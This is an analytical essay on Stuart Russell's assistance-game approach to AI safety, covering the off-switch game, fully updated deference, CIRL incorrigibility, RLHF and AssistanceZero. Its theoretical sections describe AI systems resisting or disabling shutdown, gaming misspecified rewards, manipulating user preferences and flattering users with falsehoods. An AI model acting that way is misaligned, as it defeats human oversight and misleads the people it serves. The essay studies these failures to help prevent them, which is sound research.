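# Stuart Russell's case for changing AI research through universities and textbooks

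## What does Russell want AI researchers to change?

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author, with Peter Norvig, of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the most widely used textbook in the field. He also leads Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which he founded in 2016 to work on what he considers a mistake in the field's foundations. He describes the mistake in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and in a long 2020 interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*.

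### The standard model

Russell calls the prevailing approach to AI the "standard model." In this model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. People give the machine an objective, and it chooses actions to achieve it.

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the assumption that objectives are given in advance back to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and not about ends, and finds it under different names in several fields. A search algorithm, such as a route planner, starts with a goal and a cost for each step and looks for the path with the lowest total cost. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the designer writes a reward function that scores each outcome, and the program learns to collect as much reward as it can. Statisticians minimise a loss function, which measures how far predictions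 fall from the truth. Control engineers minimise a cost function, typically the distance between what a system does and what they want it to do. In every case, the objective comes from outside the system, and the mathematics doesn't allow for it being wrong.

Russell accepts that the standard model can work. Deep Blue and AlphaGo both follow it, and in chess the objective really is checkmate. But nobody can write down everything that people care about, so an objective for a machine acting in the world will leave something out. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and forgot that this would include his food and his daughter.

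An incomplete objective may do little harm when the optimiser is weak, but a strong optimiser finds whatever scores best, including outcomes the designer never pictured. Russell's favourite laboratory example is a simulation by Karl Sims, who wanted to evolve creatures that could run and scored them on the top speed of their centre of mass. As Russell tells it, evolution produced enormously tall trees that scored well by falling over. The result was harmless in a simulation, but a more capable machine acting on a larger scale would exploit the same kind of gap between what the designer wrote and what the designer meant.

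Such a machine could resist being switched off, even without a survival instinct. As Russell likes to put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If a machine's only objective is to fetch coffee, and it can predict that being switched off would prevent this, it will rate disabling the switch above leaving it alone.

Russell thinks social media has already shown what happens when an algorithm is given a slightly wrong objective. A reinforcement learning algorithm rewarded for clicks can raise its score by showing people what they like. It can also show them a series of items that makes their tastes more predictable, which earns it more clicks later. In the interview Russell called this "totally hypothetical because I haven't seen the code" that Facebook or Google runs, though a little later he described the effect as fact. His caution is better justified, because the mechanism requires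 an algorithm that learns over a sequence of recommendations, and he could not say whether the companies used one. He said himself that a supervised learner, which only predicts from labelled examples, might narrow people's interests without pushing them in any direction.

By Russell's account, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, told him online that nobody would be stupid enough to put an incorrect objective into a powerful machine. When Russell asked about click-through, LeCun answered that Facebook no longer used it because it was the wrong objective.

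### The revised model and the assistance game

Russell's alternative, the revised model (CHAI calls it the "new model"), rests on three principles:

1. The machine's only purpose is to realise human preferences.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

"Behaviour" here includes choices, commands, requests, permissions and even doing nothing, all of which count as evidence of what people want. The safety comes from the machine's uncertainty about its objective. An uncertain machine can treat a person shouting "stop" as evidence that it has misjudged what people want, while a machine that is certain of its objective learns nothing useful from the shout. An airline website that asks whether you prefer an aisle or a window seat is a trivial example of this uncertainty about preferences, and Russell wants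 to extend it to everything.

Russell points out that uncertainty about the objective changes nothing if the machine can never learn more. A machine that cannot tell whether an action is worth +10 or −20 can take the average and behave as though that were the known objective. His proposal therefore depends on information about preferences flowing from people to the machine while it is running, which he considers the main difference between the two models.

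Russell and three co-authors formally defined assistance games in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which was also the games' original name. The game has two players, a human and a robot. In each round, both choose an action and then receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, the two actions, and a parameter θ that represents what the human cares about. Only the human observes θ. The robot starts with a prior probability distribution over θ's possible values and updates it as it watches what the human does. Because the two share the same reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without any rule that requires them to do so.

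Russell wants researchers to rebuild the methods in each branch of AI, from search and planning to reinforcement learning, without assuming that the objective is known. Very little of that work existed in 2020, and even his newly revised textbook still taught the old methods.

### The off-switch game

Russell's side most often cites a result about a very small assistance game. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, the robot moves first and has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce what it intends to do and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

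For example (the numbers are not from the paper), suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to an action being worth +10 to the human and 0.3 to it being worth −20. Acting at once yields an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and switching itself off yields 0. If the robot waits, a perfectly rational human will allow the action if it is good and block it if it is bad, so waiting yields an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot therefore does best by letting her control the off switch, even though it was not programmed to obey her.

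The result depends on her choice carrying information. If a coin toss decided instead, or lightning tripped the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5, which is less than acting.

Real people fall somewhere between the perfect judge and the coin. If the human makes the wrong call with probability e, she blocks some good actions and lets through some bad ones, and waiting yields 7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e. That beats acting at once as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. A robot with these beliefs will put up with a very poor judge. A more confident robot will not:

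| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Error rate above which waiting loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | about 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | about 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | about 0.02 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfect human, waiting is never worse than acting, however confident the robot is. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. With an imperfect human, the more confident the robot is, the less human error it takes to make acting better than waiting. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can be quite confident about what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

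Overconfident robots are hard to correct, but making a robot as unsure as possible would make it less useful. The same paper found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants produces less value for its user, and that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### Does deference last?

The table illustrates the main technical objection, which is that a robot in an assistance game becomes more confident as it learns, and this leaves less room for human error. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has worked on the same problem from outside mainstream AI, has made this objection under the name "fully updated deference". He argues that if people know something about the objective that the robot does not, the robot has a better option than letting them switch it off. It can avoid the switch,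 keep observing until people have nothing left to teach it, and then act on its conclusions. A capable robot could foresee this at the start, so it would have an incentive to resist before it had finished learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and only then decide.

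The robot may do no harm if it ends up with the right preferences, but it is worrying if it has learned all it can and is still wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that drew Russell and Yudkowsky into a written exchange, describes a hypothetical machine whose designers made it care about people's favourite colour but otherwise left it with the goal of making paperclips. The machine asks for the colour, learns that it is red, and has no further use for human advice.

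Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already quantified a closely related failure. In his example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. One system in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever it learns about θ. In 5 per cent of runs, the system has this error and θ is 1, so the score is −50. These runs lower the expected score by 2.5, and since no run can score more than 2, the expected score is negative. An off switch does not help, because the faulty system calculates that obeying it would forfeit reward. Hard-coding obedience raises the expected score to 0.9, but the loss returns once the system finds a route on which nobody can press the switch.

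Carey's faulty system can be very unsure of θ and still ignore the switch, because the error is in a part of the model that it doesn't doubt. He objects that people want an off switch for when everything else has failed, but the theorem applies only when the robot's prior and reward formula are correct. He asked for a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even when the rest of the system was badly wrong.

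In a reply printed by Astral Codex Ten, Russell argues that the paperclip story assumes an absurd prior. A machine can become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers gave every better objective a probability of zero. If it started from a broad prior, it would approach the truth gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way. Russell adds that the final answer doesn't have to be perfect, because a machine that delivered 99.9 per cent of the achievable benefit would probably still do far better for people than they could do for themselves. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well short of certainty. He expects any learning rule that anyone now knows how to write to produce a result far from what people value.

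The blog's author thought the main question was whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that people couldn't correct, and that seems right. The critics have the stronger argument about the off switch. People will rarely need the switch if the prior and the model of human behaviour are correct, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will work if they are incorrect. The critics' case against the wider claim, that an uncertain objective is better than a fixed one, is much weaker. A machine with a fixed wrong objective would ignore the switch too, and Yudkowsky granted that having a machine learn preferences is an improvement on writing them in by hand.

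Later work has mostly added conditions to Russell's off-switch argument. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports him on one point, that a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch when the human is only boundedly rational. This makes uncertainty necessary in that case but does not show that it is sufficient. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human and the robot both see the whole situation, and proves that the robot may then have reason to avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. Each may know something the other doesn't, so a decision that is sensible given the human's evidence can look like a mistake given the robot's.

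Repeating the game can also make the robot ignore a shutdown order. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, the game runs for 100 rounds. The human rejects the robot's first proposal and tells it to shut down, but the robot stays on because some other proposal might be worth trying in the remaining 99 rounds. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", fixes this, because a shutdown order then means that no other proposal is worth hearing. Adding a penalty for each question undermines deference again, since the robot will sometimes act without asking. These failures are fairly mild, because the robots in these examples typically pause or fall back on caution and are unlikely to take the action the human has just refused.

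Other researchers have proposed different ways to make machines defer to people. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the machine five objectives in strict order of priority, including deference, access to the off switch and a bounded reward for the task. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Elliott Thornley's proposal for an agent that has deliberately incomplete preferences and is neutral about how long it runs. Such an agent would not need to be uncertain about its objective.

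### Reading preferences from behaviour

All of this assumes that the robot can learn what people want by watching them, which Russell acknowledges is hard because people's actions do not reliably reflect their preferences. He gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that treated her as perfectly rational would infer that she wanted to lose. To avoid that, it needs a model of how people make mistakes as well as what they want.

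A single move in a game can fit both "she wanted to win and blundered" and "she wanted to lose and played well". The machine cannot learn which is right by watching more games if it can revise its assumptions about her mistakes as well as her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this. Someone has to supply a correct assumption about how people make mistakes, because the behaviour alone cannot provide it. The problem would remain even if people were perfectly rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when one action is best under two different goals, a machine that sees a person take it cannot become certain which goal she holds.

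Russell proposes drawing on more kinds of evidence, including what people say and write, and studying how people actually make decisions. This is a reasonable research programme, but it adds to the list of things that have to go right. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, written by someone who had spent two summers at CHAI and liked the book, raises a structural worry, that the approach seems to need component after component to be "right enough".

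Preferences also change. Russell asks whether the machine should serve the person who exists today or the one who will exist in 13 years. He concedes that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, which is uncomfortably close to his complaint about click-through. Learning its objective from people does not by itself prevent a machine from changing what they want.

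Engineers train modern AI systems by adjusting a large network step by step until its outputs score well. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that this process has no natural place to insert "be uncertain about what humans want". Russell replied that the difficulty applies only to systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable parts. This is a fair reply, but most of the field uses deep learning. Training from human feedback is the method in common use that comes closest to what Russell proposes.

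### The machine inside the world

Russell himself raised the further problem that AI theory ordinarily treats a machine's program as separate from the world. Information comes in and actions go out, but the program doesn't change. A real machine runs on hardware that is part of the world, so it could alter its own program by telling a technician to swap a chip or change the wiring, which the mathematics leaves out. Russell compared the problem to cryptography, where a code may be provably unbreakable in an abstract model, but an attacker can still find out what someone is typing by bouncing a laser off the window of the room.

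He therefore told Wiblin that the three principles are "not enough" by themselves to guarantee a safe system, and he thought MIRI's work on agents embedded in their environment was relevant to the gap. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method that, according to the paper, works even when the agent is aware that it exists. The method rewrites the machine's goal so that the machine accepts corrections, rather than leaving the machine unsure what the goal is.

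## Why does he look to researchers, textbooks and teaching?

Russell's revised model still lacks most of the algorithms and theorems it needs, and he thinks AI researchers are the people who can supply them. When Wiblin asked in the 80,000 Hours interview where people worried about AI should put more effort, Russell said the main thing within the AI community was replacing the standard model. He gave his reasons at different points in the interview, and together they form a four-step argument. First, the standard model has to change before anything else. Second, changing it is technical AI research. Third, that research needs simple problems that a whole field can share. Fourth, no law can require the new methods until somebody knows how to build them.

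### Changing the field from inside

Russell wants to start with the standard model because he believes fixed objectives cause the failures. He said this was easier for him as an AI researcher. MIRI's staff come from a different background and are outside the mainstream AI community, which he thought might partly explain why they work on other problems. He considered MIRI's research "not mistaken" but would not have started there. In *Progress Report*, CHAI's account of its first four years, Russell (2020) mentions that he has served on MIRI's advisory board and that CHAI hopes to work with MIRI on agents embedded in their environment.

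One result in that report shows what a mainstream position can add. Researchers at MIRI had conjectured that two programs with limited computing power could cooperate by inspecting each other. The difficulty is that each program will cooperate only if it knows that the other will, which depends on what the other knows about it, and so on. Andrew Critch began formalising the conjecture at MIRI. After moving to CHAI, he took the work through peer review, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019.

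Russell did not expect his reputation to win the argument. He suspected that most of the 10,000 deep learning researchers who attend NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, did not know what the argument was. He used to go through the common objections in his talks, but stopped when the list reached about 28 and took too much time. He predicted that nobody would ever announce a change of mind, and that within a few years researchers would be saying that of course no one had ever believed in fixed objectives. If he is right about how the field changes, a method that people adopt because it works will change it more than another debate would.

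### Harder than ordinary AI research

Russell told Wiblin that "you have to be an AI researcher" to do this work, because it is ordinary AI research made "a bit more difficult". A machine in the revised model has to learn its objective from a person who is acting at the same time, and also find a good way to achieve it. Russell describes the revised model as strictly more general, with the standard model as the special case in which the machine is already certain of what people want. A new planning algorithm therefore has to handle everything the old one could and more. Designing one takes an AI researcher, though a philosopher can point out that objectives are uncertain.

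Some researchers had practical reasons to begin work on systems that are uncertain about their goals. Asked whether anyone had built a useful one, Russell named Dorsa Sadigh, Chelsea Finn and Anca Dragan, who work on robots that interact with people. He saw their field as a partly independent route to the same idea. A robot that shares a room with someone has to work out what she is trying to do, even if it only needs to stay out of her way.

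### Small problems that a field can share

Few researchers work on the general question of how a machine could optimise an objective. Most study narrower versions that add assumptions, for example that the machine can see the complete state of the world. Russell argues that these assumptions make progress possible.

Russell described how long the different versions of the standard model took to develop. Aristotle set out what was in effect a planning algorithm: working backwards from a goal, through the actions needed to achieve it and what those actions require, to something already true. By Russell's reckoning, people took another 2,000 years to see the importance of uncertainty and develop probability. A century later, their interest in gambling led them to combine probability with degrees of value, instead of a goal that is either reached or missed. Moving from money to utility, a measure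 of what an outcome is worth to someone, took a further century. Additive rewards, which divide utility into a reward for each step, arrived only in the twentieth century, with papers in the 1930s and Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s.

Additive rewards are a good example of what a simplifying assumption can do. Suppose a planner can choose among 10 actions at each of 20 steps, which makes 10²⁰ possible plans. If the rewards simply add up, and the next state depends only on the current state and action, the planner can start at the last step and work backwards. At each stage it records the best total it can still collect from each state:

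Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₋₁(s′) ]

Here Vₜ(s) is the best expected total from state s with t steps left, R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in that state, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. With 1,000 states, the planner evaluates 1,000 × 10 × 20 = 200,000 combinations, which a computer can do almost instantly.

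The formula assumes the machine knows R, but in the revised model it doesn't. Its best action then also depends on what it might still learn about the human, so it has to plan for changes in its own beliefs as well as in the state of the world. This makes the problem much larger, and researchers need new assumptions to make it manageable.

Any such assumptions have to include how information about the objective reaches the machine. Russell pointed out that nobody can prove theorems about an open-ended conversation, so researchers have to fix a protocol, in which the human does one thing and the machine another, and then prove what follows from it. The off-switch game is a protocol with a single proposal and a single reply. Russell listed several others that CHAI had tried by 2020. In inverse reward design, the human writes down a reward, and the machine treats it as rough evidence of what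 she wants, reliable mainly in the situations the machine was trained on. A delivery robot trained on dry roads would therefore be cautious on ice. In another approach, the machine infers preferences from the state in which people have left the world, without having to watch anybody, much as a path that bends around a flower bed suggests that people care about the flowers.

Nobody yet knew which protocols would become standard, and more basic questions were also open. In the standard model, the separation principle justifies building the part of a machine that tracks the world separately from the part that decides what to do. Russell lists among the open problems whether anything similar holds for assistance games and, if so, whether better perception always helps.

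This history is a good argument for simple protocols, but it gives little reason to expect them soon. Russell said he and his colleagues would try to fill the gap "in the next few years", while his account of how the corresponding gap in the standard model was filled covers more than two thousand years. The work should go far faster now because researchers already have probability and utility to start from. They still have to agree on which simplified problems to study, and no single group can decide that for a field.

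### What a law could require

When Russell explained the risks to a US congressman named Delaney, Delaney quickly asked what legislation to pass. Russell told him to wait. He thinks it is premature to make everyone build AI according to his three principles, because there is "no point" in requiring something that no one knows how to do. He also opposed stopping the industry until researchers had worked out how to do it.

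This rules out a law that mandates the revised model before the research is done, but it leaves room for laws that don't depend on the results. Regulators can test what a product does to people without telling engineers how to design it, and Russell favours something like the US Food and Drug Administration for algorithms. He suggested trying recommendation systems on test groups to see whether people's views became more extreme. He would also ban machines from impersonating humans. He considers policy work extremely important in the long run and compared it to the rules on who may design a bridge.

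### The textbook

Russell had sent the fourth edition of his textbook to the publisher the day before he spoke to Wiblin. On the podcast Practical AI, also in 2020, he admitted that the first three editions had "solidified" the standard model by using it to unify all of AI in a single framework. Chapters 1 and 2 of the new edition, which explain what AI is and what an intelligent agent does, tell students that this model is wrong and present the revised model instead.

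The technical chapters in the new edition of *Artificial Intelligence* mostly still rely on the old assumptions. Russell told Wiblin that the search algorithms still assume a known goal and cost, and that the methods for planning under uncertainty still assume a known reward. He called this "a big gap". In the book, he and Norvig call it "perhaps unfortunate" that almost all of the technical material reflects the standard model. They add that there are some early results within the new framework, and point to the off-switch result in a later chapter.

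Russell gave CHAI's donors and supporters a more favourable description, writing that the fourth edition includes most of the technical material from CHAI's listed papers. Both accounts can be true, because CHAI's results would take up little space in a book of more than a thousand pages. In the international edition, Russell and Norvig devote about four pages to "Unknown Preferences", three to learning by imitation and inferring rewards from behaviour, and seven to "Humans and Robots". That comes to about 14 pages out of roughly 1,050, while the introductory chapter on search alone takes up 47. No chapter or section has "assistance game" in its title, so any coverage of these games comes under other headings.

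Russell said in 2020 that almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries used his and Norvig's textbook, and the publisher now puts the number at more than 1,500. The 2020 figure must reflect the use of earlier editions, since the fourth had only just appeared. Neither figure shows how many lecturers assign the opening chapters and how many go straight to the algorithms. A student who reads the whole book will learn that the standard model is a mistake but still spend most of the course practising it. The textbook can spread a new method very widely, but researchers have to produce one first.

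### CHAI's strategy

CHAI's stated goal is to develop what is needed to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". It is a small organisation for such a task, with nine faculty investigators, about 25 PhD students and a staff of five in 2020. Russell acknowledges that "massive resources worldwide" go into the standard model, and he concludes that CHAI has to persuade other researchers to adopt the revised model and develop it themselves.

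Russell writes that the revised model must become the normal approach in the mainstream community rather than stay within "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". CHAI therefore aimed most of its papers at the most selective general conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics, including NeurIPS. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) repeats this passage word for word. CHAI is also based in Berkeley's main AI laboratory, where its students work alongside people who have no particular interest in safety.

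Another aim is what Russell calls "legitimacy building". CHAI's members say openly in their papers that they want to reduce the risks from AI, hoping to make it easier for others to publish and apply for funding on the same subject. Russell believes the papers have helped make safety a respectable field, though he offers no measure of this. He reports that CHAI's annual workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 150 in 2020. A little over half of the 2020 participants said they had made significant changes to their work because of it. That is encouraging, but CHAI had chosen them on the recommendation of earlier participants, and they were judging their own behaviour.

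CHAI's plans also depend on industry. Russell thinks the wider field is unlikely to abandon the standard model without convincing evidence that the new one can replace it in practice. He proposes to provide that evidence with products such as recommendation systems, digital assistants and personal robots, perhaps in collaboration with companies.

### Does the work need a university?

Russell does not argue in the interview that universities matter more than companies. He said that some of OpenAI's work seemed to fit within the assistance-game framework. He liked the idea of building safe systems in stages, and in about 2014 had wondered whether one system could verify that a more capable successor was safe. He was less sure about debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, and wanted to see a more concrete version. He said his own proposal was not "the only way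 to solve it" and that he was happy for others to try different things.

The stronger claim, that academia is the best place to change AI, is an inference from what Russell does and what CHAI publishes. The closest thing to a direct statement is a quotation from the biochemist Paul Berg in the 2020 report. Berg, who helped organise the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering, urged scientists at publicly funded institutions to work with the public on regulation early, warning that it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated the research. But Berg was writing about who should speak up for regulation, and Russell quotes him in a section on public awareness, so neither was discussing where researchers should develop new algorithms.

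Russell argues that the work takes an AI researcher's expertise, but many people outside universities have that expertise. His point about insiders doesn't favour universities either, because company researchers publish at the same conferences and belong to the same mainstream. They may be better placed to show that the revised model works in a product people use.

The case for universities is stronger for shared problems and teaching. A protocol can become standard only if other researchers are free to study and build on it, which academics expect and companies may not always allow. A professor can also spend years looking for the right simplified problem without having to release a product. And universities run the courses in which most researchers first learn what an AI problem is. Russell told Practical AI that his AI course at Berkeley had grown from about 25 students in 1990 to about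 900, and that only the fire marshal kept it from growing further. But universities and companies overlap even here. When the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook came out, Russell was a professor at Berkeley and Norvig was a director of research at Google.

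## Have research and teaching moved his way since 2020?

Russell predicted in 2020 that researchers would by now be claiming they had never believed in fixed objectives. He told 80,000 Hours at the time that he could already see more people working in the revised model. Six years is long enough to check, but the systems researchers build are better evidence than their accounts of what they have always believed, since he expected them to misremember.

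CHAI (2020) named two key characteristics of the revised model: the machine has no fixed, known objective, and information about preferences flows from people to the machine while it is running. Russell repeated both in 2022. Language models are the obvious systems to compare with this description, since they power chatbots and most of today's AI agents.

### Training from human feedback

A language model starts as a network that engineers train to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. *From Tokens To Agents*, a 2026 guide for researchers, describes the two steps that usually follow. Engineers first train the network on examples of instructions and good replies. Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's outputs and engineers fit a reward model to their judgements. The usual formula for the fit is:

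P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score that the reward model gives a reply. If two replies have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will split evenly between them, and if A scores 2 points more than B, it predicts that about 88 per cent will choose A. Engineers then adjust the language model to maximise:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the replies y that the model π writes to prompts x. The second is a penalty based on KL, which measures how far the model's replies have moved from those of π₀, the model before this stage. β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model may learn to write odd replies that happen to score well, much as Sims's simulation produced trees that fell over.

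So engineers already allow for the objective being wrong. But the penalty's weight, β, is the same whether the reward model was trained on thousands of similar cases or almost none, and the penalty never leads the system to stop and ask someone.

In this method, nobody writes the objective by hand, which is a real change from the reward functions Russell complained about. But engineers usually freeze the reward model once they have fitted it, then train the language model to maximise its score as though nothing else mattered. Some skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but those are normally fixed too. With either approach, the system learns preferences only during training.

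*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) comes closer to the revised model. Its reward model represents its own uncertainty and keeps learning during training, and the algorithm selects the most informative comparisons between replies. The paper estimates that this could require 1,000 times less data than RLHF on a fixed set of comparisons. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to represent uncertainty about preferences, as Russell hoped. But the algorithm uses this uncertainty to choose comparisons during training, not to make the finished assistant defer to its user.

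Other training methods have moved away from Russell's approach. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists preferences as one of several sources of training signal. Another is verifiers, which check whether an answer is right. A verifier that runs tests on code provides a fixed objective, like checkmate in chess. Training against it is a plain example of the standard model, with the usual gap between what the tests check and what the user wanted.

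### Why an assistant may not ask

RLHF typically scores one reply at a time, which can discourage a model from deferring to the user by asking what they meant. Suppose, for illustration, that a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and that a correct answer is worth 10 points and a wrong one 0. Answering the likelier meaning at once scores 7 on average. A rater who sees only a clarifying question might give it 4, since it answers nothing, so training favours guessing. If the score covered the whole conversation, the question would lead to a correct answer worth 10, less perhaps 1 for the user's trouble, so training would favour asking.

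*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds on assistance games to calculate whether a question is worth asking. The assistant is uncertain what the user intends, and the reward for meeting that intention arrives only when the conversation ends, so the benefit of asking can outweigh the drawbacks.

Training an assistant over whole conversations requires something to play the user, normally another model. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared this method with ordinary training on single replies. Only the assistant trained with a sufficiently human-like simulated user consistently matched or beat the one trained on single replies.

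### Did language models ever fit the standard model?

The same systems allow a reading more favourable to Russell's prediction. People tell a chatbot what they want, correct it and change their minds, and it adjusts. It fills in much of what they leave unsaid and sometimes replies with a question. In the ordinary sense of the words, the machine is receiving preference information while it runs, and on a far larger scale than anything Russell described in 2020.

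This meets CHAI's runtime criterion in a weak sense. In an assistance game, a correction changes what the machine is trying to achieve, whereas a language model receives it as more text to respond to and follows it because training favoured replies that follow corrections. The difference shows when training favoured other kinds of reply. In November 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), Russell complained that developers train chatbots to please users, who may then hear what they want to hear even when it is false.

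Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) questions whether "objective" is the right word. Turner argues that reward is a signal that strengthens some patterns of computation in a network and weakens others. A network trained this way need not pursue reward, any more than it need pursue anything else present during training. Russell had already told Wiblin that common kinds of reinforcement learning agent have no representation of their objective at all, but he still called such an agent "just an optimizer of that objective", which doesn't follow on Turner's account.

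If Turner is right, a frozen reward model does not mean that the assistant has a frozen objective, and the standard model may never have described language models well, particularly since they are trained mostly to imitate human text. That would weaken Russell's diagnosis but give little reason to trust the systems more, because a network with goals that nobody chose is not uncertain about human preferences in the way the off-switch theorem requires.

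Russell thinks imitation brings a separate danger. In talks and testimony in 2023, he argued that people write to achieve goals, such as persuading or selling, and that a network trained to reproduce their writing may acquire similar goals and pursue them itself. A household robot should learn that its owner wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself. Russell (2023), in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, added that nobody designs language models "in the traditional sense" and that they work by unknown principles. His evidence was about Go, where CHAI researchers had beaten superhuman programs with a silly strategy that no human player would fall for. This shows that excellent average performance can hide a basic failure, but it isn't direct evidence about goals.

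### Building houses with AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-authored, reports the largest experiment on the revised model so far. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each incorrect block. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

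A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed because it put most of its early blocks in the wrong places and so learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself. Assistance games are meant to avoid giving the assistant this kind of incentive to work against the human.

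AssistanceZero, the algorithm that worked, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions based on that prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves. That search requires the score and the next position, but in an assistance game both depend on a plan that the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero's network therefore also predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and the search uses those predictions.

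It also needed a realistic simulated human to practise with, which tests the first section's worry about inferring preferences from behaviour. After three minutes, real people had finished about 25 per cent of a house. Simulated people who chose nearly the best action every time had finished around 80 per cent, and those who copied recorded human moves about 9 per cent. Those who combined copying with planning had finished 26 per cent. The assistants that had practised with near-perfect humans performed worst, so assuming that people are rational measurably hurt performance.

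Laidlaw and colleagues then compared the finished assistant to one trained to imitate a human expert, first using the simulated human and then 16 real participants. After a practice round, each participant built the same house in every condition, in random order.

| Assistant | Actions the simulated human needed | Share of the house the assistant built | Helpfulness, rated by people from 1 to 5 |
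|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained by imitation | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others like them. A small human action changed what the machine was trying to build, as Russell intended with his runtime criterion.

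The result is only limited evidence against RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues did not run. They left it out because its usual form has no second player and because a single move, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge. The goals were also unusually well defined, since each participant had an exact blueprint that never changed. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior was about right. The experiment therefore does not address Yudkowsky and Carey's worry about what happens when the prior is wrong.

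Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how the method might replace RLHF for language models. Messages would be the moves, and written descriptions of tasks would be the hidden goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the task was done. For code, the judge could use tests that the user cannot see, which would reward the assistant for finding bugs the user would miss. The assistant would no longer gain by fooling the user but might still gain by fooling the judge, so the plan moves some of the difficulty from the reward model to the judge.

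### What has followed

Russell also co-authored a theoretical successor, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which gives the first efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games with a proof of how well they perform. In each round the human acts first and the assistant responds. The two have to develop a shared code, because the human's action both earns reward and signals what she wants.

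The problem is hard because there are so many possible codes. With 10 preferences and 10 actions for each player, the human has 10¹⁰ ways to act on her preferences and the assistant has 10¹⁰ ways to respond, which makes 10²⁰ pairs. The new algorithms avoid searching them all. Over T rounds, their total reward falls short of about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the best pair's by an amount that grows roughly as T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, the average shortfall per round is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and keeps shrinking. If the players share a codebook at the start, the total shortfall grows roughly as √T, and the average after 10,000 rounds is 0.01.

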